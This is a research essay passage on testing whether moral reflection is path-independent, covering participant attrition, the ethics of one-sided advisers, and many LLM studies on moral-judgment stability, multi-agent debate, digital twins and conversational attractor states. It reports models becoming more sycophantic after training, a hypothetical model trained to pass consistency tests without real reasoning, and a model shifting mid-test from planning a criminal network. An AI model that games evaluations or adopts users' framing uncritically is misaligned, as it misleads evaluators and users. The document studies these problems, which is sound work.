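The participants would be unusual, since few people give up a week to think about ethics. Under the proposal, they could be recruited inside or outside effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Its members have often read the same books and know the same arguments, so agreement among them could easily come from a shared bias. It would be better to hold separate retreats for farmers, nurses and people who normally avoid such events.

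### People who leave and people who talk

Long studies lose participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people and had usable answers from 288 in the second round and 241 in the third, partly because they excluded people who failed attention checks. Of the 1,410 people in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 (29%) gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 in all five. If 29% of participants finish, researchers who need 770 to finish have to recruit about 2,700.

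Losing people also biases the results if the two advisers drive away different kinds of people. Suppose each adviser talks to 400 people, 200 of whom condemn eating meat, and neither adviser changes anyone's mind. One adviser keeps pressing people to condemn it, and half of those who disagree get fed up and quit. Of the 300 who remain, 200 condemn eating meat, or 67%, compared with 50% in the other group. The pushy adviser looks persuasive, but the difference comes entirely from people quitting.

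The best remedy is to ask everyone for a final verdict, including those who quit. If some don't reply, the researcher can calculate the lowest and highest possible results. In this example, 100 of the 400 people are missing, so the true share who condemn eating meat is between 50% and 75%, and she can't rule out that the adviser had no effect.

Contact between participants is another problem. If Anna's roommate at a retreat tells her about the farms on the first night, Anna no longer hears the arguments in the order the researcher chose. People who talk to each other also become more alike, so each one adds less information. By the formula for similar advisers, if the correlation between people at the same retreat is 0.1, 20 participants give about as much information as 7 independent ones. If everyone at a retreat hears the arguments in the same order, a study that needs 385 independent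 people per order needs about 56 retreats per order.

Keeping participants apart avoids this, but people normally discuss moral questions with their friends, and Anna might not trust a verdict she reached without discussion. A researcher could have some people reflect alone and others in groups.

### Assigning people to advisers

Giving people an adviser that may change their values is more serious than asking them which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. If the study works, some participants will leave it with moral views they wouldn't otherwise have had. In the experiments by Teng and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues, much of the change lasted at least two weeks.

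Normally, researchers get people's consent and explain the experiment afterwards. Both are harder here. If Anna knows that her adviser will push her to condemn eating meat, she will be on her guard, and the results will apply only to people who have been warned. If she doesn't know, she hasn't consented to being pushed. A reasonable compromise is to tell all participants that the advisers have different leanings and that they will learn at the end which way their own adviser leaned.

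Telling participants afterwards what the adviser was instructed to do may not undo its effect on their views. A participant may reply that the instructions don't matter to her because the adviser's arguments were good. Asking whether she is glad she took part doesn't show that the change was harmless, since the adviser may have shaped the values she uses to answer. It would be better to ask people beforehand which changes in their views they would consider harmful, and to leave out questions that might lead to those changes.

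An average change of zero shouldn't reassure an ethics board. Kallus makes the general point that a change with no average effect can still harm many people. For example, an adviser might make some participants kinder to animals and an equal number more callous.

Letting all participants talk to the opposing adviser afterwards would be fairer to them, but it would turn the study into a crossover, so the researcher could not measure the long-term effect of having only one adviser. Participants must also be free to quit at any time, even though those who quit are often the ones the researcher most needs to hear from.

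In medicine, researchers usually justify random assignment by saying that experts don't know which treatment is better. The same argument could justify randomly assigning people to one of two thoughtful advisers who disagree about eating meat, but not to an adviser who defends slavery. But to test whether people can resist a bad adviser and still reach the correct verdict, a researcher needs questions where the correct verdict is clear, and those are the questions on which it is hardest to justify giving anyone a bad adviser.

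## Running the tests on language models and simulated people

A language model can go through Anna's month twice without remembering the first time. During a conversation, it works from what it learned in training, which stays fixed, and from the text so far. A researcher can return the model to its starting point by deleting the text, or copy the text and have two copies of the model continue from the same point with different advisers. She can therefore observe both V(s, o, a) and V(s, o′, a) for the same reflector, and can do so thousands of times. She can even test an adviser who defends slavery without the risk of making a human participant's values worse.

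Copying also lets a researcher find where two paths separate. Suppose a model condemns eating meat in 80% of the runs that begin with farms and 40% of the runs that begin with nutrition. She can save the conversation after each argument, run fifty continuations from each saved point, and see after which argument the gap appears. She can also ask for a verdict at every stage in a separate copy, so the question doesn't affect the rest of the run, as it might with a person.

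### The steps of a full test

A full test of a model would go roughly like this:

1. Choose a question, a model and its settings, and keep them fixed.
2. Give the model a starting view, and check that it holds this view by asking about related cases.
3. Write the arguments and choose several advisers. Draw orders at random from those in which each argument comes after whatever the model needs to understand it.
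4. Run every combination of starting view, order and adviser many times, each time from a fresh copy.
5. Ask for the verdict in the same words at the end of every run. If the answer isn't a plain yes or no, someone who doesn't know which run it came from should classify it.
6. For each of the three tests, compare runs that differ only in the starting view, only in the order or only in the adviser, and subtract the repeat disagreement.

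With three starting views, ten orders, three advisers and 20 repeats, this takes 1,800 runs.

Suppose that 16 of 20 runs condemn eating meat in one order and 10 of 20 do in another. A run from the first group and a run from the second disagree 50% of the time. The 20 runs in each order make 190 pairs. In the first order, 64 of these pairs disagree (16 × 4), or 34%, and in the second, 100 do (10 × 10), or 53%. Repeat disagreement averages about 43%, which leaves an excess of about 7 percentage points. Squaring the difference between 80% and 50% would give 9 points, because that method counts some of the chance variation in two small samples as an effect of order.

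Researchers partly choose the noise level by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the model is supposed to pick the most likely word every time. Suppose the model answers with a single word, and changing the order lowers the chance of "yes" from 51% to 49%. If the model picks words according to their probabilities, the excess disagreement is 0.04 percentage points. At a temperature of zero, the same small change in probability produces an excess of 100 percentage points, because the answer is always "yes" in one order and always "no" in the other.

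For one-word answers, it is better to read the model's probabilities directly, if the developer makes them available. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% in one order and 60% in the other, the excess is 0.3², or 9 percentage points, and the researcher needs only two queries to calculate it. This doesn't work for a verdict reached after long reflection, because the verdict depends on everything the model wrote along the way, so she still needs many runs.

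### Whether a model has a starting view

The second step may be the hardest. The researcher could tell a model to answer as a cattle farmer, but then the result depends on the model's prediction of how easily cattle farmers change their minds. Or she could use several models as reflectors and let each start from its own view, but that works only if each model has one.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences are coherent. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder with seven rungs. Models then chose between each rung and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better rung at least as often as a worse one. For example, if it chooses "a farm gives its pigs straw" over "a town repairs its library" 60% of the time,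 it shouldn't choose "a farm gives its pigs straw and lets them outdoors" over the library repair only 50% of the time.

Across 16 combinations of model and settings, an average of 59.5% of these comparisons kept the right order over all seven rungs. The figure ranged from 10% for a model without the usual post-training to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Reasoning raised the figure in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it.

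This is a strict standard, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Most comparisons still showed a reliable trend. When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they could tell which outcome was better. They didn't apply this consistently when they compared the rungs with something else.

A test of convergence therefore needs more than one question to establish where a model starts. If a model answers that eating pork is fine but eating beef is wrong, and can't give a reason for the difference, it may have no settled view about meat. If it has none and later agrees with the other models, it hasn't converged with them from a different starting point.

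### Reversing two options

The simplest way to test whether order matters is to swap two options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongs and asked which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. The seven principles make 21 pairs. The study used six sets of these pairs, at different levels of severity, and showed the models every pair in both orders.

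Wasson and colleagues tested whether the choices in each set fitted a single ranking of the principles. A set doesn't fit if, for instance, a model picks disloyalty as worse than unfairness, unfairness as worse than injury, and injury as worse than disloyalty. Of the 60 sets (five models, six levels of severity, two orders), 36 fitted a ranking. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 cases, each case being one model at one level of severity. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders in three of its six cases.

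A ranking of seven principles changes if the order reverses a model's slight preference between two of them, so this doesn't mean that 87% of the choices changed. But some changes were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Averaging hid this problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all sets and both orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of these models, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. A researcher who averages Anna's verdicts over many orders could similarly report a consistent moral outlook that she didn't hold at the end of any run.

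The experiment tested order-independence only in a very simplified form. It changed the order of the options, not the order of any arguments, and the models answered immediately with reasoning switched off.

### Changing the wording and the way of asking

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gives the most careful measurement of noise. The study used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote the posts by making small edits (such as changing the weather), retelling the story from another point of view without the forum's jargon, or adding a persuasive remark. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or answered that they couldn't tell.

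They judged each original post three times. The first column of figures below shows how often these three verdicts weren't all the same. The other columns show how often the verdict on a rewritten post differed from the majority verdict on the original.

| Model | Original, three runs not unanimous | Small edits | Persuasive remarks | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
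| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

The researchers conclude that the effect of small edits is largely within the noise. This is slightly too favorable to the models, because three runs are more likely to disagree with each other than one run is to differ from the majority. If a model's runs are split between two verdicts, a new run on the original post would differ from the majority only about a third to two-thirds as often as three runs would fail to be unanimous. The average noise is therefore about 3% to 6%, so small edits may have changed a few percent of verdicts. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, roughly 20 points above the noise.

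Some of that excess may come from removing the jargon. Without it, a model may not recognise a forum where most narrators turn out to be in the right. Some responses to the persuasive remarks may also be reasonable. If the narrator says that most people thought he overreacted, that is weak evidence that he did. Blame for the narrator rose by 4.3 points when he reported such criticism and by 1.9 points when he insisted he had done nothing wrong, so the models weren't simply siding with him.

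Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for verdicts on 100 unaltered posts. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, which sets up the model before the conversation starts, changed 22.5%. Giving the models the post without any instructions changed 55%.

The paper describes the way of asking as the largest influence, but only the last of these figures is clearly larger than the effect of point of view. The sample for this part was also different. It had equal numbers of each main verdict, and so more cases where everyone or no one was at fault, which are the least stable verdicts. Without instructions, the models mostly gave advice, which another model had to translate into a verdict. When two people classified 100 such answers, they chose the same category only 66% of the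 time. Different answers also need not be inconsistent, since a friend may comfort someone whom a judge would blame.

This experiment shows how much features unrelated to the moral question can affect a verdict, which is the kind of influence path-independence is meant to exclude. It doesn't exactly match any of the three tests, because it had no arguments to reorder, no advisers and no controlled starting views. The result is also a reason to word the final question the same way in every run of a full test. Otherwise, a researcher could easily mistake a 20-point effect of the wording for an effect of the adviser.

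### Reflecting with other models

A second model can act as the adviser. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 posts from the same forum, chosen because human commenters disagreed about them. In the parallel version, each model gave a verdict before seeing the other's, then had up to three more rounds to reconsider. In the turn-taking version, the second model saw the first model's verdict and explanation before giving its own.

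In the parallel debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 went along with the other model much more often. Nearly 90% of the debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude ended in agreement in the first round when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% did when GPT-4.1 spoke first. For comparison, the two models agreed in 66% of cases when neither had seen the other's verdict.

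The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all the debates. For each participant that had already chosen a verdict in the same round, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict were about nine times as high, and Gemini's were about five times as high. Claude's odds hardly changed.

GPT-4.1 therefore resisted changing its answer once it had committed to one, but was easily swayed before then. A test of adviser-independence could give opposite results depending on whether the researcher asks for the reflector's view before the adviser speaks. The same might be true of Anna, who would perhaps have argued harder for bacon if the adviser had asked her opinion on the first evening.

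Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, so they did not directly measure how often verdicts change when a debate is repeated. But GPT-4.1 gave opening verdicts on the same posts in two sets of parallel debates, before seeing any reply. It cleared the narrator in 78.8% of posts in one set and 84.9% in the other, so at least 6% of its verdicts apparently changed without any argument. That much noise could explain small differences between debates, but not a gap between 90% and 40%.

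The experiment is close to a test of adviser-independence, and it also tests the effect of speaking order. It doesn't isolate the effect of argument order, because the models came up with different arguments in each debate. All three models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Even an adviser identical to the reflector can change the reflector's judgment. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it is to harm someone for the greater good. Each model did this alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself, which discussed the case for six rounds. When the harm was direct and personal, as in pushing a man off a bridge, all six models rated it more acceptable in groups, though GPT-4.1's change was significant only in groups of three. Overall, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as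 high in groups. Ratings of less personal harms, such as diverting a trolley, did not change significantly.

Copies of a model share the same training and leaning, so a one-sided adviser can't explain the shift. But the groups also had several rounds to reconsider and were told to work towards a shared judgment. To separate these effects, a researcher could have a single model reconsider its answer six times on its own. If its answer shifted just as much, the cause would be the extra reflection rather than the group.

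It isn't clear whether the shift was drift. Human groups have shown a similar shift, and discussion might help people and models see that five deaths are worse than one. But Keshmirian and colleagues found that the pattern behind the shift differed between models. Some groups became more willing to break rules when a lot was at stake, while groups of Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some actions with worse outcomes overall, which would be hard to describe as moral progress.

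### Thinking for longer

Many models can now write out their reasoning before they answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times with this feature on and three times with it off. Switching it on changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably noise, because a model's three answers in the same mode differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode.

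The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each answer. Thinking changed the theory they named in 9% to 19% of scenarios, more often than it changed the verdict. But the named theories were also noisier than the verdicts, varying on 4 to 22 scenarios even between identical runs.

This comes closest to a test of convergence if the five models count as reflectors with different starting views. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Some increase was likely anyway, because scenarios selected for disagreement tend to show more agreement on a second try, just as extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle. Among the 79 scenarios on which all five models had agreed, four gained a dissenter. Madur adds that the improvement would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

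All of this reflection was brief. Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens (words or parts of words), or a sentence or two, and Qwen's averaged 2,639, or a few pages. By comparison, an hour of conversation every evening for a month would come to roughly 270,000 words.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make verdicts more stable. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on the forum posts, changing how the question was asked still altered 19.4% of verdicts. When a model checked its conclusion under all three ways of asking, its verdicts agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it checked under none of them. The checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since hard cases would lead to both.

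*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) studied the reasoning within single answers. Three models reasoned about 1,200 moral questions in four prescribed steps, and for each step another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories. The theory with the most points changed in 55% to 58% of transitions from one step to the next.

The changes behind these switches may be small, so they don't necessarily show that a model can't make up its mind. An even split would give each theory 20 points, and the leading theory in each model's average for a step always got fewer than 29, so a slight shift could put a different theory in front. The instructions also told the models to consider multiple perspectives in the third step. Switching isn't obviously a fault either, because in a separate experiment by Huang and colleagues, models that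 had to stick to one theory matched the benchmark's answers less often.

To test whether switching theories makes a model easier to persuade, Huang and colleagues tried three kinds of persuasion on each of 20 answers that had kept to one theory (stable) and 20 that had not (unstable). The models at least partly changed their judgment in 88.3% of attempts on the unstable answers and 68.3% on the stable ones. The 120 attempts used only 40 answers from two models, so they are weaker evidence for this difference than attempts on 120 separate answers would be. Most of the difference came from arguments about consequences, which succeeded 80% of the time against unstable answers and 40% against stable ones.

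For adviser-independence, the lower of the two overall figures is perhaps more worrying, because even when a model had reasoned from one theory throughout, a persuasive message usually changed its judgment. But the experiment followed single short answers and didn't compare different starting views, orders or advisers, so it didn't directly run any of the three tests.

### Standing in for a particular person

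All these results are about models, but Anna wants to know about herself. A researcher might try to help by building her digital twin, a simulation of a particular person that is usually a language model with a long record of that person's answers in its instructions. If the twin were accurate enough, the researcher could use it to simulate a thousand versions of Anna's month.

The best-known early attempt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and GPT-4o then used each transcript to answer surveys as that person. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched the real person's answer about 69% of the time. When the real people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their answers about 81% of the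 time.

Park and colleagues therefore describe the simulations as 85% as accurate as the people themselves (69 divided by 81). This doesn't mean a simulation is right 85% of the time. Simulations based only on facts such as age, sex and politics scored 71% on the same scale, so the interviews helped, but much of the accuracy didn't depend on them.

Later results were less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng et al., 2025) compared people with their digital twins in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from each other, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.

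A twin can have high accuracy and a low correlation. If 75% of people say that hunting for food is acceptable, a twin that always gives that answer will be right 75% of the time, even though it uses no information about the person it is simulating. The correlation is more informative for Anna, because she already knows what most people think about meat.

### Predicting a change of mind

A twin that gave all of Anna's present answers correctly might still be useless for these tests, which depend on how her views would change. Two people can give identical answers today and react very differently to an argument. For example, one may eat meat because she has never thought about whether it's wrong, while the other has concluded after years of thought that it's acceptable. Researchers can survey people about what would change their minds, but people aren't always good at predicting this.

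Ordinary accuracy can also hide the failure. Suppose 1,000 people who eat meat without qualms go through Anna's month, and 100 of them condemn the practice by the end. Twins that never change their minds will predict the final verdict correctly for 900 people. Suppose another set of twins predicts 100 changes and gets 60 of them right. These twins miss 40 people who changed and wrongly predict a change for 40 others, so they are right about 920. The two sets score 90% and 92%, although the first detects none of the changes and the second detects most of them.

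The underlying model may also affect how easily a twin changes its mind. In the parallel debates, GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict, while Gemini often did. A twin of the cattle farmer might therefore be impossible to persuade when built on GPT-4.1 and easy to persuade when built on Gemini. A researcher could check this by building each person's twin from several models. If the twins' reactions depend more on the model than on the person, they reveal little about the person.

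Some evidence suggests that simulations can predict people's reactions in addition to their opinions. Park and colleagues also repeated five social science experiments with their participants and the simulations, and the same four findings replicated in both groups. But these were average effects in short experiments. Simulations can get an average right while being wrong about who changes, and the effect of a few minutes of reading may not predict the effect of a month of argument.

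A researcher can check the twins by comparing them with real people who go through the same reflection. She would interview participants, build the twins, and record the twins' predictions before any of the real conversations begin. She would then randomly assign participants to orders and advisers, and score the twins on how well they predict changes in verdicts as well as the final verdicts. The twins should at least be more accurate than guessing that nobody changes or that everyone changes by the average amount. A baseline group should spend the month without an adviser.

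It is harder to check a twin's prediction that Anna is sensitive to order, because the real Anna goes through only one order. But the researcher can check such predictions for groups. Suppose the twins predict that a quarter of the participants are sensitive to order, and that all of these are more likely to condemn eating meat if they hear about farms first. If 70% of this group condemn it when they hear about farms first and only 40% when they hear about nutrition first, while order makes almost no difference to the other participants, the twins have identified a real difference in sensitivity to order. Detecting the gap between 70% and 40% would take about 40 people from this group in each order, or around 320 people in the whole study.

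A twin could be useful even if it failed this check. If its verdict depends on when it hears the argument about fish, Anna can go back to that argument and see whether she judged it fairly, without having to trust the twin's verdict.

A successful check would validate the twins only for the kind of reflection that the real people went through. Twins that correctly predict the effects of a one-hour conversation may still mispredict the effects of a month or ten years of reflection. Some of the most tempting uses of a simulation involve far longer reflection, such as finding out what Anna would think after reading everything ever written about animals. No real person has done that, so there is nobody to compare the twin with.

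## Passing the tests without discovering anything

A developer could train a language model to end every discussion of meat by saying that eating meat is wrong. A researcher could tell the model to start as a cattle farmer or a lifelong vegetarian, shuffle the arguments and replace the adviser, and the verdict would always be the same. The model would pass the exact versions of all three tests with zero repeat disagreement, even though no argument had influenced its verdict.

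The verdict could still be correct. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right on mild days, and its readings always agree with each other. To find out that it is stuck, someone has to put it in hot water. The three tests make no comparable change, because they keep the set of arguments the same. We can write the verdict as V(s, o, a, g), where *g* is that set. A reflector who is discovering something should reach the same verdict when s, o or a changes, but should be able to reach a different one when *g* changes in a way that matters.

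So a test of moral discovery must also check whether the reflector responds to good arguments. One simple measure is the share of runs in which a sound argument changes the verdict, minus the share in which a flawed argument for the same conclusion does. With invented figures, three kinds of reflector might look like this:

| Reflector | Changes after a sound argument | Changes after a flawed argument | Difference |
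|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Agrees with everyone | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Thinks it over | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

A small difference isn't always a fault. If Anna heard a sound argument years ago and has already taken it into account, she may not react to it now, so the arguments should be new to her. The researcher should also measure responsiveness on the question being studied, because a model might weigh arguments about zoos carefully but give a fixed answer about slavery.

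### Rewarding a model for good arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, 2026) tests whether training a reflector to argue well makes it both more consistent and more often right. The reflector in the test is a small language model, Gemma-4 4B.

The training material consisted of 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program had checked that each dilemma contained two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and wrote eight answers each time. It then judged its own answers by comparing every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Answers that won more comparisons received a higher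 reward.

The model judged arguments reasonably well to begin with. When it was shown 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, each in both orders, it picked the same argument both times for about two-thirds of the pairs. In those cases its choice agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% when the ratings were far apart.

As training went on, the model wrote *must* and *should* more often and *because* and *though* less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested it on material it hadn't seen in training. They also tried using the model without the training and putting four worked examples in its instructions, which takes much less computation. The examples were either random or chosen to demonstrate the desired behaviour.

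| | Untrained | Trained | Four random examples | Four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Sided with the narrator whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not compared | not compared |

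The first row comes from 680 morally ambiguous scenarios. Training halved the effect of swapping the options, so a researcher who ran only this test would conclude that the model had improved.

The next two rows come from posts in which people asked for advice about everyday conflicts. Each post also had a version told from the other side. In 44% of cases, the trained model cleared the narrator in both versions. If someone was at fault in each of these conflicts, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. The model also became more likely to accept the user's framing. For example, if Anna asks how to stop her sister nagging her about bacon, a model that accepts her framing assumes that the sister is nagging.

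Each fable had five possible morals to choose from, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy fell by about 3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8).

The worked examples show how easily a model can become consistent. Even random examples reduced the effect of swapping options more than training did, although the model still accepted the user's framing in 81% of posts. The chosen examples did better and were the only method that clearly reduced siding with the narrator. But with them the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without examples and 3 after training.

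The greater consistency also didn't carry over to a closely related task. When the trained model had to say which of two human-written arguments was better, its preference changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. In the cases where it gave a clear answer both times, it was about as good as before at picking the argument that people preferred. So recognising good arguments, producing arguments that a judge likes and reaching good verdicts seem to be partly separate abilities. A researcher who wants to know whether Anna responds to good arguments should therefore check whether they change her verdict, not just ask her to rate them.

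De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a model can become more consistent without becoming a better moral judge. Their results support this, but they tested only one small model and ran each version of the training only once. Two variations, one with made-up dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, gave a similar overall pattern.

The evidence about which verdicts are valid is weaker than the evidence about consistency. A model that sides with whoever tells the story is being inconsistent, so that result mainly shows that a model can be consistent in one way without being consistent in another. A model that picks the wrong moral for a fable may have misread the story rather than made a moral mistake. The figures for framing depend heavily on which model does the scoring. In the table, the models scored themselves. When a larger model did the scoring, it judged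 that the untrained model had accepted the framing in 54.3% of posts and the trained one in 58.6%. Both sets of scores show acceptance rising after training, but they differ in how common it is.

Like the study by Wasson and colleagues, the experiment changed the order of options, not the order of arguments. But it shows how a developer could improve one score without improving the underlying judgment.

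### End states that come from the process

Reflectors can also converge because of how a conversation develops. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, blank space to represent silence, or emojis (one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis).

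Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to drift towards. The company says it did not train the model to do this. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though these tests gave the model specific tasks, some harmful. In one test, the model began by planning a criminal network and ended with short mystical verses.

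The common ending depended on how long the conversation had to continue. When the copies could end the conversation whenever they liked, they stopped after about 7 turns and typically didn't reach this state. A researcher who saw only the starting points and the endings might miss this and call the result convergence. When Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, Claude described them as positive and said that such conversations should continue. Its approval is weak evidence that the conversations had led anywhere good, for the same reason that Anna's gladness about her month is weak evidence.

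Jake Eaton, who interviewed Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the pattern as some sort of feedback loop. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's positive tendencies. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 replies. A tendency too small to notice in one reply could then determine where the conversation ends.

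Longer reflection may not remove drift. If runs disagree less the longer reflection lasts, the question may have a single answer, or a small leaning the runs share may have had more time to grow.

Later research found similar patterns in other models. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Four, each from a different company, settled into the spiritual state. The other three, including a smaller Claude model, mostly did not.

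The researchers also surveyed six of the models about their beliefs, with and without a conversation beforehand. The conversations moved several models towards moral relativism, whether or not they had reached the spiritual state. It seems more likely that this kind of conversation encourages relativist answers than that reflection favours relativism, because the models had only had an open-ended chat with a copy of themselves and hadn't worked through a set of arguments about ethics.

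Different models can also settle into different stable end states. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models discuss 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves. Each model tended to end conversations in its own style across topics, assigned roles and repeated runs. When the models had no assigned side, they also settled at different levels of support for the statements under discussion. Each model could therefore look reliable on its own, even though the models did not end up agreeing with each other.

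Ko and Geiping's evidence for these separate endings includes a score that was above 1 for every model, which they read as a sign that each model's endings are distinct from those of its nearest neighbour. But the score is the average squared distance between two models' endings divided by the spread of one model's own endings, and this ratio can never be less than 1. Two models with completely intermingled endings, with the same centre and spread, would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence, because they could have come out differently. Any test of Anna's reflection must also be able to come out either way.

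Suppose, as an extreme case, that every idealized version of Anna comes to accept the same wrong idea on her way to full information, whatever she does to avoid it. The runs would all end in the same verdict, so they would pass all three tests.

A realist can easily say that the idea doesn't match the moral facts, but may have no way to detect the mismatch. A subjectivist has trouble even saying that the idea is wrong, because all the idealized Annas accept it. The subjectivist could reply that a captured mind hasn't reflected ideally, but this brings back the problem of defining ideal reflection. She could also doubt that any single idea would appeal to every well-informed mind. If facts alone can't settle what people should value, it would be strange if knowing all the facts forced everyone to adopt the same value.

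Some forms of capture would be detectable. If the captured Annas could no longer follow a proof or describe an opponent's view fairly, a researcher would have good reason to distrust them. But if they were as capable as before in every other way, the researcher would have little left to check.

### Adding controls

Tests of reflection need checks similar to those a laboratory runs on a new test for a disease. The laboratory tries the test on samples that certainly contain the disease (positive controls) and on samples that certainly don't (negative controls). A test strip that always shows "infected" passes the first check and fails the second.

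Weak arguments serve as a negative control, because they shouldn't change anyone's verdict. The difficulty is to decide which arguments are weak without first deciding whether eating meat is wrong. One solution is to use flaws that anyone can identify whatever they think about meat, such as a false premise or a conclusion that doesn't follow. For example:

- Sound: It is wrong to hurt anything that feels pain without a good reason. Pigs feel pain. So it is wrong to hurt pigs without a good reason.
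- Flawed: Everything that it is wrong to hurt without a good reason feels pain. Pigs feel pain. So it is wrong to hurt pigs without a good reason.

The two versions have the same conclusion and almost the same words, but the flawed one's conclusion doesn't follow from its two premises. If Anna finds them equally convincing, she is probably reacting to the conclusion or the tone. The researcher should also include flawed arguments in favour of eating meat, because people tend to notice mistakes more easily in arguments for views they disagree with.

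As a positive control, the researcher needs something that clearly should change the verdict. Suppose Anna condemns a restaurant for serving veal and then learns that its "veal" is made of wheat. If she still condemns the restaurant, her verdict isn't responding to relevant evidence. A reflector could pass this easy test and still ignore every difficult argument. A more demanding control would show Anna that two of her own judgments contradict each other. She may give up either one, but she shouldn't keep both.

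A third control has advisers argue for the opposite conclusion with equal skill, to check whether they could have persuaded Anna of anything. Skill is hard to match directly because it is easier to argue well for a good position, so the researcher can instead have every adviser argue both sides, to different people. Suppose one adviser moves people by 4 points when arguing against meat and by 2 when defending it, while another moves them by 3 and 1. Both are 2 points more effective against meat, so a difference in skill between the two advisers can't explain that advantage. The participants' biases still could, for example if most of them already felt guilty about eating meat.

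The effect of simply having a conversation needs its own control. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models responded more safely to harmful requests after talking to copies of themselves, especially if the conversation had reached the spiritual state. But with one of the models, a conversation about arithmetic also made attacks less successful, so the spiritual content may have mattered less than it seemed to. In Anna's case, another group could spend the month discussing arithmetic with the same adviser for the same number of hours. If they also became more opposed to meat, the arguments about pigs couldn't be the whole explanation.

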